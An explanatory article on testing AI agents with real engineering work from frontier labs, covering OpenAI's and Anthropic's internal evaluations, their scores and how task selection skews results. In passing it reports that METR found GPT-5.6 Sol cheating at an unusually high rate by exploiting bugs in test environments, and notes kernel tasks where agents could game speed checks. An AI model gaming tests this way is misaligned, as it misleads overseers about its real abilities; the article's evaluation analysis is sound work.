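# Testing AI on Real Engineering Work from Frontier AI Labs

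## What is a work item, and why test AI on it?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff spend much of their time working on software that trains the models, prepares the data, launches experiments and collects the results. The labs now give some of this work to the models and want to know how much of it the models could take over. One way to find out is to choose a task the staff have done, restore the code to its state just before they did it, and have a model attempt the same task.

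A *work item* is one unit of real engineering work from a frontier AI lab. An evaluation of this type consists of a set of work items, a way to run an AI model on each one, and a way to judge the output.

### From ticket to merged change

Most software teams move a piece of work through roughly the same steps, whether or not they work on AI. An invented example makes the steps concrete. Suppose an engineer at a lab writes: "Resumed runs start at the wrong learning rate when the GPU count changes, see thread". (No lab filed this request, and all the details that follow are invented too.)

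A run here is a training run, which may occupy many GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, for weeks. When a run crashes, engineers resume it from the last saved state, sometimes on more or fewer GPUs. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and engineers often choose it to suit the amount of data that all the GPUs together process in one step. A run that resumes on a different number of GPUs can therefore continue at the wrong rate, which can waste a lot of expensive computing before anybody notices.

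The engineer's message is a *ticket*, a short written request for work, usually addressed to colleagues who already know the context. The words "see thread" refer to a chat conversation. Without that conversation, a reader cannot tell what the learning rate should be after a run resumes, or which runs went wrong.

A colleague picks up the ticket and creates a *branch*, a separate line of the code that she can change without affecting anyone else's work. She finds the cause, edits the code, and opens a *pull request*, a proposed code change submitted for review. A continuous integration (CI) system then runs automated tests on it, as it does on every proposal. These tests are small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. Another engineer reads the change, perhaps asks for revisions, and approves it. The colleague then merges it. A *merged change*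 is one that has been reviewed and accepted by colleagues and is now part of the main codebase. In the example, the merged fix touches three files, adds one test, and took six engineer-hours. The colleague also confirmed the fix on 64 GPUs.

An *agent* is an AI model that can run commands, edit files and work through many steps on its own. A program around the model passes its commands to a computer and returns the output, repeating this until the model stops or uses up its budget. To test an agent on the learning-rate ticket, evaluators would give it the ticket and a *snapshot*, a frozen copy of the code, software and data from just before the fix. Afterwards they might run *hidden tests*, automated checks that the agent cannot see, or compare its solution with the *reference solution*, the change that the engineers merged, though that change may not always be a good standard.

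### What AI research and development covers

Fixing the learning rate is engineering, but it serves research, and the two are hard to separate at a lab. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from the research organisation GovAI, divides AI research and development (AI R&D) into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Running one can be as simple as starting a program, or it can mean distributing the work over many machines and watching a large training run for signs of failure. Staff monitoring such a run rely on rules of thumb and intervene as it proceeds. The definition includes safety and security research as well as work that makes models more capable.

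Most of this work leaves some trace in code, but some parts leave much less than others. A decision to try one idea and drop nine others may never produce a ticket or a pull request. Chan and colleagues observe that existing tests of AI on AI R&D mostly cover software engineering, and they ask for more tests of activities such as generating and choosing ideas. Tests that draw only on a lab's code will have the same gap, however realistic each item is.

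### Tickets, merged changes and nominated problems

Evaluators can collect work items from a lab's tickets, from its merged changes, or from problems that staff nominate.

Tickets record requests as people made them, before anyone knew the answer. An agent working from a ticket has to cope with vague wording and mistaken guesses about the cause, which are part of the job. The ticket tracker also includes requests that nobody ever got round to. But a ticket provides nothing to grade against unless somebody finished the work and linked the result. Small repairs are often missing, because an engineer who spots a fault and fixes it in ten minutes often won't file a ticket. Tickets also leave out much of what their readers already know. For example, the learning-rate ticket is fifteen words long, and two of those words refer the reader elsewhere.

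Merged changes are the easiest material to turn into a test. Each comes with the code before and after, usually some tests, the reviewer's comments and a date. But merged changes leave out the work that people tried and gave up. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, 2026) studied about 33,000 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub. Changes to documentation, CI and build settings had the highest merge rates, and bug fixes and performance improvements had the lowest. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and touch more files, and they often failed the project's automated checks. If the work of a lab's engineers follows a similar pattern, a test made only of merged changes will contain too many easy tasks. It may not, since these were agents' proposals to public projects.

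A rejected change can still be a good one. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempts by agents to fix something. Failing tests and incomplete fixes explained many of the failures, but so did workflow and timing. Some of the rejected work would make good test items, but a test built only from merged changes would leave it out.

The record can also mislead about the work that did get in. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 agent-written pull requests, concluded that the outcome alone is not enough to assess an agent, because reviewers steer it with feedback and sometimes add commits (saved sets of edits) of their own. Merged code may also need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests by agents with human merges in the same projects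 and found that the odds of a later verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' merges. This matters for labs because their own merged changes increasingly mix human and AI work. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Suppose the learning-rate fix had broken something else, and a second pull request had repaired the damage a week later. An evaluator who used the first merge as the reference solution would be grading agents against a faulty answer.

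Staff can fill some of these gaps by nominating problems, including ones that may have left no code behind. For example, a researcher may remember spending a week on a training run that degraded for no visible reason, or on a result that would not replicate, and eventually changing a setting or deciding to stop. Staff can also supply context that a ticket leaves out. But they nominate the puzzles they remember and miss routine work, which may be most of the work. Because they already know the answer, they also tend to make the problem sound clearer than it was at the time.

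### Why labs and outsiders want the answer

Several labs have tied safety commitments to how much AI R&D their models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then have stricter security controls in place. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI R&D. Its leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and its lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These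 terms may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

Test results inform these decisions. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it reported that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, had reviewed the evaluations and found both models below High in all three areas the framework tracks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also includes critical capability levels for machine learning R&D.

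Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold that the company can meet in either of two ways. One is that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects the rate of progress to double, and automation of research or engineering is a plausible cause of much of the acceleration. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two years of progress, for a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81.

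Work items bear much more closely on the first of Anthropic's conditions than on the second. An agent that closes the learning-rate ticket has done something an engineer would otherwise have done, and enough such results, over a fair range of work, are evidence about substitution. They do not measure the pace of progress. Anthropic warns against treating doubled researcher productivity as a doubled rate of progress, because doubling the inputs to research need not double its output. Work items are better suited to testing OpenAI's High threshold, because a research engineer's assistant spends the day on roughly this kind of work.

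The labs' own judgements show why they could use better evidence. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was getting harder to confidently rule out an earlier AI R&D threshold in its policy, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November the company declared the current threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic based the determination on the models it expects to have and its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had published its view that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two positions are compatible, but the determination rests on a forecast, and tests on real work are one of the few ways to see what present models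 can do inside a lab. Anthropic has also admitted that it did not always notice at once when its model development sped up, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

Outsiders have less evidence, and they disagree about how to interpret it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, describes some observers who see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critic on an AI safety forum objected that OpenAI itself certifies where it stands relative to this threshold, and that the framework has no workable definition of a "generational" improvement. The critic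 proposed basing a halt on an independent body's measurement of how long a task AI can complete. Whether or not that is the right trigger, the complaint is fair, because a threshold does little for the public if only the company can tell when it has crossed it.

### How handmade tasks differ from lab work

Evaluators can write tasks themselves instead of using real work, though this takes a lot of care and has limits. The best-known example for AI R&D is *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It contains seven machine learning engineering environments. In one, the participant speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. Others involve a scaling-law experiment, which predicts how a model's performance changes with its size and training data, or fine-tuning the old language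 model GPT-2 to answer questions. Humans and AI agents work under the same conditions, each with a starting solution, a machine with one to six GPUs, and a way to score their progress.

Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Of these, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution, so the tasks were possible but far from trivial. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours split across separate attempts and only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

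The agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models from 2024, so their scores don't describe current systems. The reasoning behind the test is less dated. Wijk and colleagues reason that if agents do significantly worse than experts under equal conditions, the agents probably cannot automate the experts' work. But an agent that beats the experts on seven tasks may still fail at the job, so knowing how the tasks differ from the job becomes more important as agents improve.

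Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are smaller in scope than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops. They also note that their results may understate what agents can do, because an agent's text costs very little next to an expert's time, so agents might do better on a larger budget. Chan and colleagues make a similar criticism of benchmarks in general, adding that real R&D involves coordination across projects. They think people can learn from a rising score that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it still is.

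The learning-rate ticket differs from a RE-Bench task in each of these ways. It has no score to improve, and an agent would have to work out what a correct resume looks like before it could check its work. The agent would also have to find the three files to change in a large codebase that other people are editing at the same time. The engineer's final check used 64 GPUs, more than ten times as many as the largest RE-Bench machine has. At six hours of work, the ticket is shorter than one RE-Bench attempt, so its difficulty comes more from its surroundings than from its length, and an evaluator has to rebuild those surroundings.

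## Which evaluations of this kind exist?

OpenAI has described three tests that it built from its staff's past work, and it has since retired two of them. The descriptions appear in its system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that a lab publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic has described at least two tests built from its own staff's past work.

### OpenAI's pull-request test

OpenAI's pull-request test comes close to the evaluation of the learning-rate ticket sketched earlier. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the company calls it "OpenAI PRs" and explains that it wants to know when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer. The test works like this:

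1. The evaluators take a pull request from an internal OpenAI repository and load the code as it stood before the change.
2. They give the agent a prompt that describes the required changes.
3. The agent edits the files, using command-line tools and Python.
4. When the agent finishes, hidden tests run on the result.

The agent succeeds only if it passes every test for the task. People write the prompts, tests and some hints, though OpenAI does not explain what the hints contain or when an agent gets one.

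An agent given the learning-rate fix in this form would see, instead of the fifteen-word ticket, a description written by someone who knows the solution, perhaps "recompute the learning rate from the new GPU count when a run resumes". The hidden tests might check the resumed rate for a few different GPU counts, but nobody would repeat the engineer's final check on 64 GPUs. The test therefore covers the work from a clear request to working code and leaves out finding out what the original ticket meant.

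OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) still uses the old name. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) instead reports on "Monorepo-Bench" (a monorepo is one large repository that holds the code of many projects). The steps are described in nearly the same words, so this is probably the old test under a new name. But in November OpenAI wrote that it took the tasks directly from internal pull requests, while in March it wrote of "pull-request style contributions." It also moved the test from machine learning research to software engineering and research engineering. The newer wording leaves open whether every task is a change that an employee really made.

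Scores rose over this period, but OpenAI stated few of them in the text. In January 2025 OpenAI judged that its o3-mini model still performed poorly on tests of real-world machine learning research. In November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max set a new record among OpenAI's models on the pull-request test. The March 2026 card gives exact figures of 59.33% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 54.00% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Both figures are consistent with 150 attempts (89 and 81 successes) or a multiple of 150, but the card does not give the number of tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking in March and GPT-5.5 in April each did slightly better than the models they were compared with.

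OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench with GPT-5.6, saying it was becoming saturated, meaning that scores no longer distinguished strong models. The explanation is a little puzzling because the last published score was only 59%. Perhaps GPT-5.6 scored near the top in an unpublished run. Or scores may have levelled off somewhere above 60% because the remaining tasks contained an obstacle that no model could get past, such as a hidden test that expects a function name the prompt never mentions. In that case, the unsolved tasks are evidence of flaws in the test and are a poor measure of the models. OpenAI has not published enough to determine the reason.

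### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests whether an agent can find and explain the cause of a problem. OpenAI chose 20 research and engineering problems from its own past, including unexpected drops in performance, training measurements that looked wrong, and subtle bugs. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches. The test gets its name because each problem took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve.

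The agent works in a container (an isolated computing environment) that holds the code and the artifacts of the original runs, such as logs and experiment data. OpenAI reports pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Score | Successes, if OpenAI made 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.16% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.5% | 9 |
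| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% (press reports) | 2 |

OpenAI's written comments on the results are consistent with the press figure for GPT-5.5 but do not confirm it. OpenAI gives a score only for the best of the three models it compared, GPT-5.3-Codex at 5.8%, so GPT-5.5 scored below 5.8%.

With only 20 problems and one attempt at each, a single lucky diagnosis raises a model's score by five percentage points. A model that could solve half of all such problems would often score ten points too high or too low, depending on which 20 it got.

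None of the published scores is a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts at each of the 20 problems. A score of 4.16% is one success in 24 attempts, and the smallest multiple of both 20 and 24 is 120. The other scores also fit 120 attempts, including the one from the press (2 out of 120 is 1.67%). That would mean about six attempts at each problem.

Repeating attempts makes the score finer-grained but adds no new problems. GPT-5.4 Thinking's five successes may have come from five different problems, or all from one problem that it solved five times out of six. The score would be the same, though the abilities are quite different. GPT-5.4 mini, the smaller model, had four more successes than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but this is weak evidence that it is better at diagnosis. A standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 2% to 9% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and from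 about 5% to 15% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The real ranges are wider, because six attempts at the same problem are not independent.

Still, leaving out the mini model, each newer model scored lower than the one before, which is odd because OpenAI's models were improving at most other things over the same period. The whole drop, from ten successes to two, amounts to little more than one problem going from always solved to never solved, so it may be noise.

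OpenAI dropped the test with GPT-5.6, explaining that a review had found some problems to be unsolvable under test conditions. It did not list them or say why they were unsolvable. The people who first solved a problem may have used information that was not in the container, for example by rerunning an experiment or remembering that somebody had replaced a machine the day before. Even a perfect agent would have scored below 100%, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how far below. If half of the problems were unsolvable, every score in the table would double when measured against the rest.

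For both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that performance on its self-improvement tests allowed it to rule out the High threshold. A very low score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A is weaker support for that conclusion than it looks, because some of the failures would have happened however good the model was. OpenAI also dropped two of the four tests behind its safety judgement on GPT-5.5 at the next release. That judgement may well have been right anyway, since GPT-5.5 also had trouble with real research bugs in another test.

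The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking also has the clearest comparison between the two retired tests. The model solved 59% of OpenAI's internal tasks in one test and 4% in the other. Some of the gap comes from the form of the tasks, since writing code to a clear description is easier than diagnosing an unexplained problem, and some comes from unsolvable problems. But much of it must come from selection, because OpenAI built the first test from ordinary code changes and the second from problems that had held up its projects.

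### Debugging OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI still uses a test of 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI argues that debugging matters because bugs waste computing time and delay the testing of ideas. It expects models to improve at debugging before they improve at other research skills, because finding bugs often means searching through a lot of information without having to build anything new. The test also includes six tasks in alignment auditing, the search for ways a model behaves contrary to its developers' intentions. In these, the model must rediscover misbehaviour or a bad environment that OpenAI had found in a real experiment, with no hint about what to look for.

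GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI then reported a meaningful improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It scored 78.05%, which OpenAI said was still below its indicative threshold for High, the score it treats as a sign that a model may have reached that level.

OpenAI's comments on each model make the direction of change clear, but these figures don't establish a jump of 28 points. A score of 78.05% is 32 successes out of 41. No whole number of successes out of 41 gives 50.5% (20 gives 48.8% and 21 gives 51.2%), so the GPT-5.5 score must involve partial credit or some kind of averaging.

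Scores also depend on what counts as a success. In a side analysis of GPT-5.5, OpenAI counted an attempt as a pass if it gave any help that would unblock the researcher, even a partial explanation of the cause. It then grouped the bugs by what it called very rough estimates of how long each would have taken an experienced researcher, and found that the model was less reliable on bugs that would have taken longer. The generous pass rule suits the High threshold fairly well, because that threshold describes an assistant, and a good assistant often helps without finishing the job. It would be a poor rule for judging whether a model could replace the researcher. If Astra's score rests on the same rule, Astra gave no useful help on nine bugs.

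The debugging test now sits alongside four others, none of which OpenAI describes as past staff work. The closest to that is KernelGen 1P, in which the agent writes and speeds up kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. The agent gets a development environment, reference materials and tests for correctness and speed, and must avoid tricks such as running the calculation on the ordinary processor instead. An OpenAI engineer might well recognise the work, and the knowledge it needs is probably hard to find in public. But the task is a constructed exercise with a clear measure of success, much like an environment in RE-Bench.

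NanoGPT is further from the lab. The agent has one GPU and tries to train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible. Its score is the share of the baseline training time that it saves:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

OpenAI limits the score to between 0 and 1. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model in about 28% of the baseline time, or 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI warns that success at this scale does not show the ability to plan and carry out a frontier training run. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has five hours and one GPU to improve a small open model on a public benchmark, choosing its own data and training method. The last of the four, a revised MLE-Bench, consists of 72 public machine learning competitions.

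OpenAI describes the new set as giving a "richer and more grounded view" of self-improvement. It is richer, because the agent has to run experiments and decide what to try next, which the pull-request test never required, and a continuous score gives more information than pass or fail. But in April three of the company's four self-improvement tests used its internal work, and now only one in five clearly does. The tests also change too often for anyone to follow OpenAI's progress on a fixed set of its own work for even one year. Of the five tests in the November 2025 card, only the competition test remains, in revised form. The others included SWE-Lancer, built from paid freelance programming jobs, and PaperBench, in which agents replicate published research papers.

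### Anthropic's tests of judgement and review

Anthropic collected 129 moments from its own past work when a researcher had taken a detour, and had its models choose the next step. The score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

This evaluation tests the decision about what to do next, which fills some of the gap that Chan and colleagues complained of. Its scoring is also finer than that of OpenAI-Proof Q&A, since one moment changes the score by 0.8 points instead of five. The 13-point gain comes to about 17 moments. Two separate random samples of 129 moments would differ by that much by chance only about one time in thirty, so the improvement is probably real, and the evidence is likely stronger if the same moments were used both times.

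The choice of moments makes the score hard to interpret, though. The set includes only moments when the researcher's choice turned out to be a detour, and these are far less common than moments when the researcher chose sensibly. A score of 64% therefore cannot show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A model that tends to avoid the obvious next step might even score well on this set, yet do badly in ordinary work, where the obvious step is usually right. Anthropic could check for this by mixing in moments when the researcher chose well. Hindsight is also a problem, because some detours are reasonable bets that didn't pay off, and a model that makes the same bet has not necessarily shown poor judgement.

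In its other test, Anthropic ran automated review over past code changes and found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had all got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time, so catching a third would have been a real gain.

The usefulness of such a reviewer depends on how often it raises false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 merged changes, 30 cause incidents and the reviewer catches 10 of them. If it also wrongly objects to 2% of the other changes, engineers have to read about 200 mistaken warnings to get those 10 useful ones, and they may stop reading carefully. The result also concerns running a product more than AI research. Research code probably has at least as many bugs, but a bug in an experiment may produce a wrong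 result without ever causing an incident that anyone notices.

### Proposals for more

Others besides Chan and colleagues have asked for more evidence of this kind. An April 2026 paper on how companies should report the risks of models they use internally includes the question of what share of tasks a model solves in the company's real codebase.

OpenAI's pull-request test came close to measuring the share of engineering tasks a model can do, with a score of 59.33% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But that share depends heavily on which tasks count, as the 4% score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A shows. A company required to report a single share could choose the tasks that suited it, perhaps without meaning to. A reporting rule would need to specify how the company selects tasks and require it to replace them regularly, because the pull-request test lasted only one more release after GPT-5.4 Thinking.

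Outside evaluators have their own reasons to want such results. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected an unusually high rate of cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, and did not consider its estimate robust. According to OpenAI, METR looked instead at other evaluation results and at incident reports that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR's judgment on this question, which work items also address, therefore already depended partly on evidence from inside the lab.

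Results on real work would also test one of METR's assumptions. According to OpenAI, METR said in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that benchmarks like its time horizon tended to overestimate what systems can do in the real world, and that it had not seen them significantly underestimate it. If that still holds, agents should usually do worse on a lab's own tickets than on handmade tasks of the same length. Other people could check this if a lab published both scores for the same model.

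## Which work items should be chosen?

The choice of tasks can greatly change a score, as it did in OpenAI's two retired tests. To learn how much of a lab's work an agent can do, evaluators need a *sampling frame*, the full list of work from which they draw the items. If they instead start with whatever the lab's systems happened to save and discard the awkward cases, which is much easier, they can't tell how well the remaining items represent the lab's work.

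### What each filter removes

A piece of work can become a test item only if somebody wrote it down and, for most tests, colleagues merged the result. The evaluators must also be able to check a new solution and afford to rerun the work, and the item must not expose secrets.

Choosing only work that left a written record excludes many decisions, and requiring a merged change also excludes abandoned experiments. For example, a researcher might spend a week on a new way of filtering training data, see no gain, and delete her branch. Much research goes like this, and knowing when to stop is part of the skill, but a test made only of merged changes has no items where the right answer is "this won't work".

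Requiring a check for each work item excludes documentation, tidying of old code, and changes whose effect appears only in a finished model, such as a new mixture of training data. If the check must be a set of tests that fail before the change and pass after it, the requirement can exclude far more. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) built benchmarks from the merged changes of five groups of developers at Meta. None of the groups had recorded such tests, so this rule would have excluded every item. The researchers had a language model grade the solutions instead.

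The cost limit excludes large training runs, and with them much of the work that only a frontier lab does. Practical problems also limit which items can be used. For one of Meta's five groups, the test machines could not at first load all of the code, so the first set of items covered only five projects. On that set, the model expected to be weakest repeatedly beat a middle-ranked one. Once the machines could load everything, the models ranked as expected on a new set. The researchers had by then replaced the weakest model with a newer one, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the missing projects may well have caused the odd ranking.

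To protect secrets, a lab has to leave out items that contain passwords, customers' data or unreleased methods, at least when outsiders run the test. The items with unreleased methods are probably the work closest to the lab's next model.

The filters may leave the easier work and make scores too high, and some evidence points that way. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, includes the main contributors' ratings of how independently AI worked on each part of the project. They rated operational tasks such as experimentation and deployment as high as level 4 of 5, where AI plans and carries out work within goals that people set. They rated the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people specify. These are the contributors' own impressions of one project, but design is also the work that merged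 code records least well.

Other evidence points the opposite way. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents succeed without help at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing software for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. Monitoring mostly produces alerts and restarts, which seldom lead to a merged change. A test built from merged changes would therefore leave out monitoring, which OpenAI's agents do best, and keep the inference and serving work they do worst. So the filters distort the score, and we need evidence about the discarded work to tell in which direction.

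### A funnel in numbers

The filters used to choose work items can hide a lot. Suppose a lab merges 1,000 changes in three months, and evaluators want to turn them into a test.

| Requirement | Changes left | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues merged it | 1,000 | |
| A test can check the result | 520 | Documentation, tidying, changes to training data |
| It runs again on a few GPUs | 290 | Large training runs, work on whole clusters |
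| It contains no secrets | 170 | Unreleased methods, customers' data |
| The request still makes sense | 120 | Requests that relied on a lost conversation |

The agent solves 84 of the 120 surviving items, or 70%. Its success rate on all 1,000 of the lab's merged changes would be 8% (84 changes) if it failed all 880 discarded changes, and 96% (964 changes) if it solved them all. Without some assumption about the discarded changes, evaluators can say only that the true rate lies between these two figures.

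In general, if a share *f* of the work survives and the agent solves a share *s* of what survives, then

*f* × *s* ≤ success on all the work ≤ *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*)

The range is 1 − *f* wide, here 88 points, and its width depends only on how much work the filters remove. A better agent shifts the range without narrowing it. An agent that solved all 120 items could have a true rate anywhere between 12% and 100%. More attempts at the same 120 items don't narrow the range either.

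The range narrows if we assume that the discarded changes are at least as hard as the surviving ones, because the agent's success rate on all the work is then at most 70%. That assumption may be fair for large training runs, but it looks wrong for documentation, which had one of the highest merge rates among the agents' pull requests that Ehsani studied. The funnel also counts only merged changes. If the lab did another 1,000 pieces of work that never led to a merge, the 84 successes would be out of 2,000, and the range without that assumption would widen to between 4% and 98%.

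### Problems that people remember

Asking staff for problems avoids some of the filters, but it can badly distort the score. Suppose an engineer fixes 100 bugs in a year. Ninety are routine, and an agent would solve 80% of them. The other ten are very hard, and it would solve one. The agent would solve 73 of the 100, but if evaluators ask the engineer for ten interesting bugs, she will probably name the very hard ones, and the agent will score 10%. OpenAI-Proof Q&A has this bias by design, because each of its problems had held up a team for more than a day.

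Success stories also make poor test items, because people pick them after the model has succeeded. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two to three days of work. The example shows what can happen, but it was chosen because it went well. The same essay reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. It describes none of the remaining tasks, which had no clear success, in similar detail.

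The purpose of the test can also influence which items are chosen. Even without any dishonesty, staff who know that a high score would bring stricter security rules may suggest harder problems than staff who hope to show off a new model.

Researchers make a similar choice when they decide what to hand to an agent. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success at tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers who have learned what an agent does badly stop giving it that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that first described the measurements, also left out tasks whose outcome the company's classifier could not determine,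 and those may well be the vaguer ones.

Evaluators who need nominations can ask each person for the last three problems they finished. This still includes work that was never recorded, but leaves people little choice over what to nominate.

### Choosing items by how they turned out

Selection on outcome means choosing items by how well somebody did on them, and it rules out a fair comparison between people and models. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good next step 70% of the time, independently of each other. If an evaluator collects only the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model has the better step in 70% of them and looks far superior. If the evaluator collects only the moments when the researcher chose well, the model can at best tie.

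Anthropic's next-step test, on which its best model beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, used only moments of the first kind. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, to check whether the judge favoured Claude's suggestions. The judge was itself a copy of Claude and could see how each session ended. It rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time, which is reassuring. But the gap between 64% and 20% also shows how much the result depends on which moments are chosen.

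Neither figure is the model's record against Anthropic's researchers. To get a rough idea of that, assume that every moment belongs to one of the two kinds and that the 20% holds for the best model too. If a share *q* of all moments are detours, the model has the better step in this share of cases:

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

The model would have the better step more than half the time only if *q*, the share of decisions where researchers go astray, were above 68%. If one decision in ten is a detour, the model has the better step about 24% of the time. Anthropic says that the comparison with people is not like for like, and it uses the 64% mainly to compare its models with one another, which is reasonable because each model faces the same moments.

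Sets of problems chosen because they took staff a long time have the same defect. Some of these problems are hard, but others took days only because the colleague who knew the answer was on holiday. If an agent solves one of those in an hour, the comparison exaggerates its advantage, since staff would usually have been faster. To avoid this, evaluators should choose items using only facts known when the work began, such as the date, the team and the type of request.

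### Sets that must rank the models correctly

The system in *Benchmark Factory* chooses items by another rule, which looks sensible at first: keep a set of items only if stronger models do better on it than weaker ones. Shahidi and colleagues published it in November 2026. Their aim was to let each group of developers at Meta compare coding agents on its own code without weeks of checking by hand. The process works like this:

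1. An AI agent writes a database query that selects merged changes from one group of teams.
2. Four models attempt each change, starting from the old code and the change's title and summary. Another model, GPT-5.5, compares each solution with the merged one and gives it a score from 0 to 100, and a solution passes if it reaches a set mark.
3. The system checks the pass rates. A model in a higher tier must beat every model in a lower tier by at least five points, and every pass rate must lie between 10% and 85%. The researchers assign the tiers beforehand, from release order and public results.
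4. If a check fails, the agent rewrites the query and tries again. If that doesn't help, it can change the prompt or repair technical faults, and as a last resort it can move the pass mark.

After five failed rounds, a person decides what to do. A person also reviews every set that the system accepts.

In one group of 96 items, Claude Opus 4.7 initially passed 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one tier below, passed 68%. The gap was too small, so the agent rewrote its query to ask for larger changes, spanning three to six files and at least 50 lines. The new query replaced 81 of the items. Opus then passed 67% and Sonnet 59%, and the system accepted the set.

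The new set separates the models better, but it represents a different job. The first set may have correctly shown that the choice between the two models made little difference for this group's ordinary changes, yet someone following the rule would treat that result as a fault in the test.

In a hypothetical team, four-fifths of the changes are simple, and any model solves 95% of them. On the remaining fifth, a strong model solves 55% and a weak one 40%. Overall, the strong model solves 87% and the weak one 84%. This set fails both checks because the gap is below five points and the strong model scores above 85%. If the agent rewrites its query to pick only the hard fifth, the set passes, and the strong model's official score is 55%. A reader who takes that as the share of the team's work that AI can do will underestimate it by 32 points.

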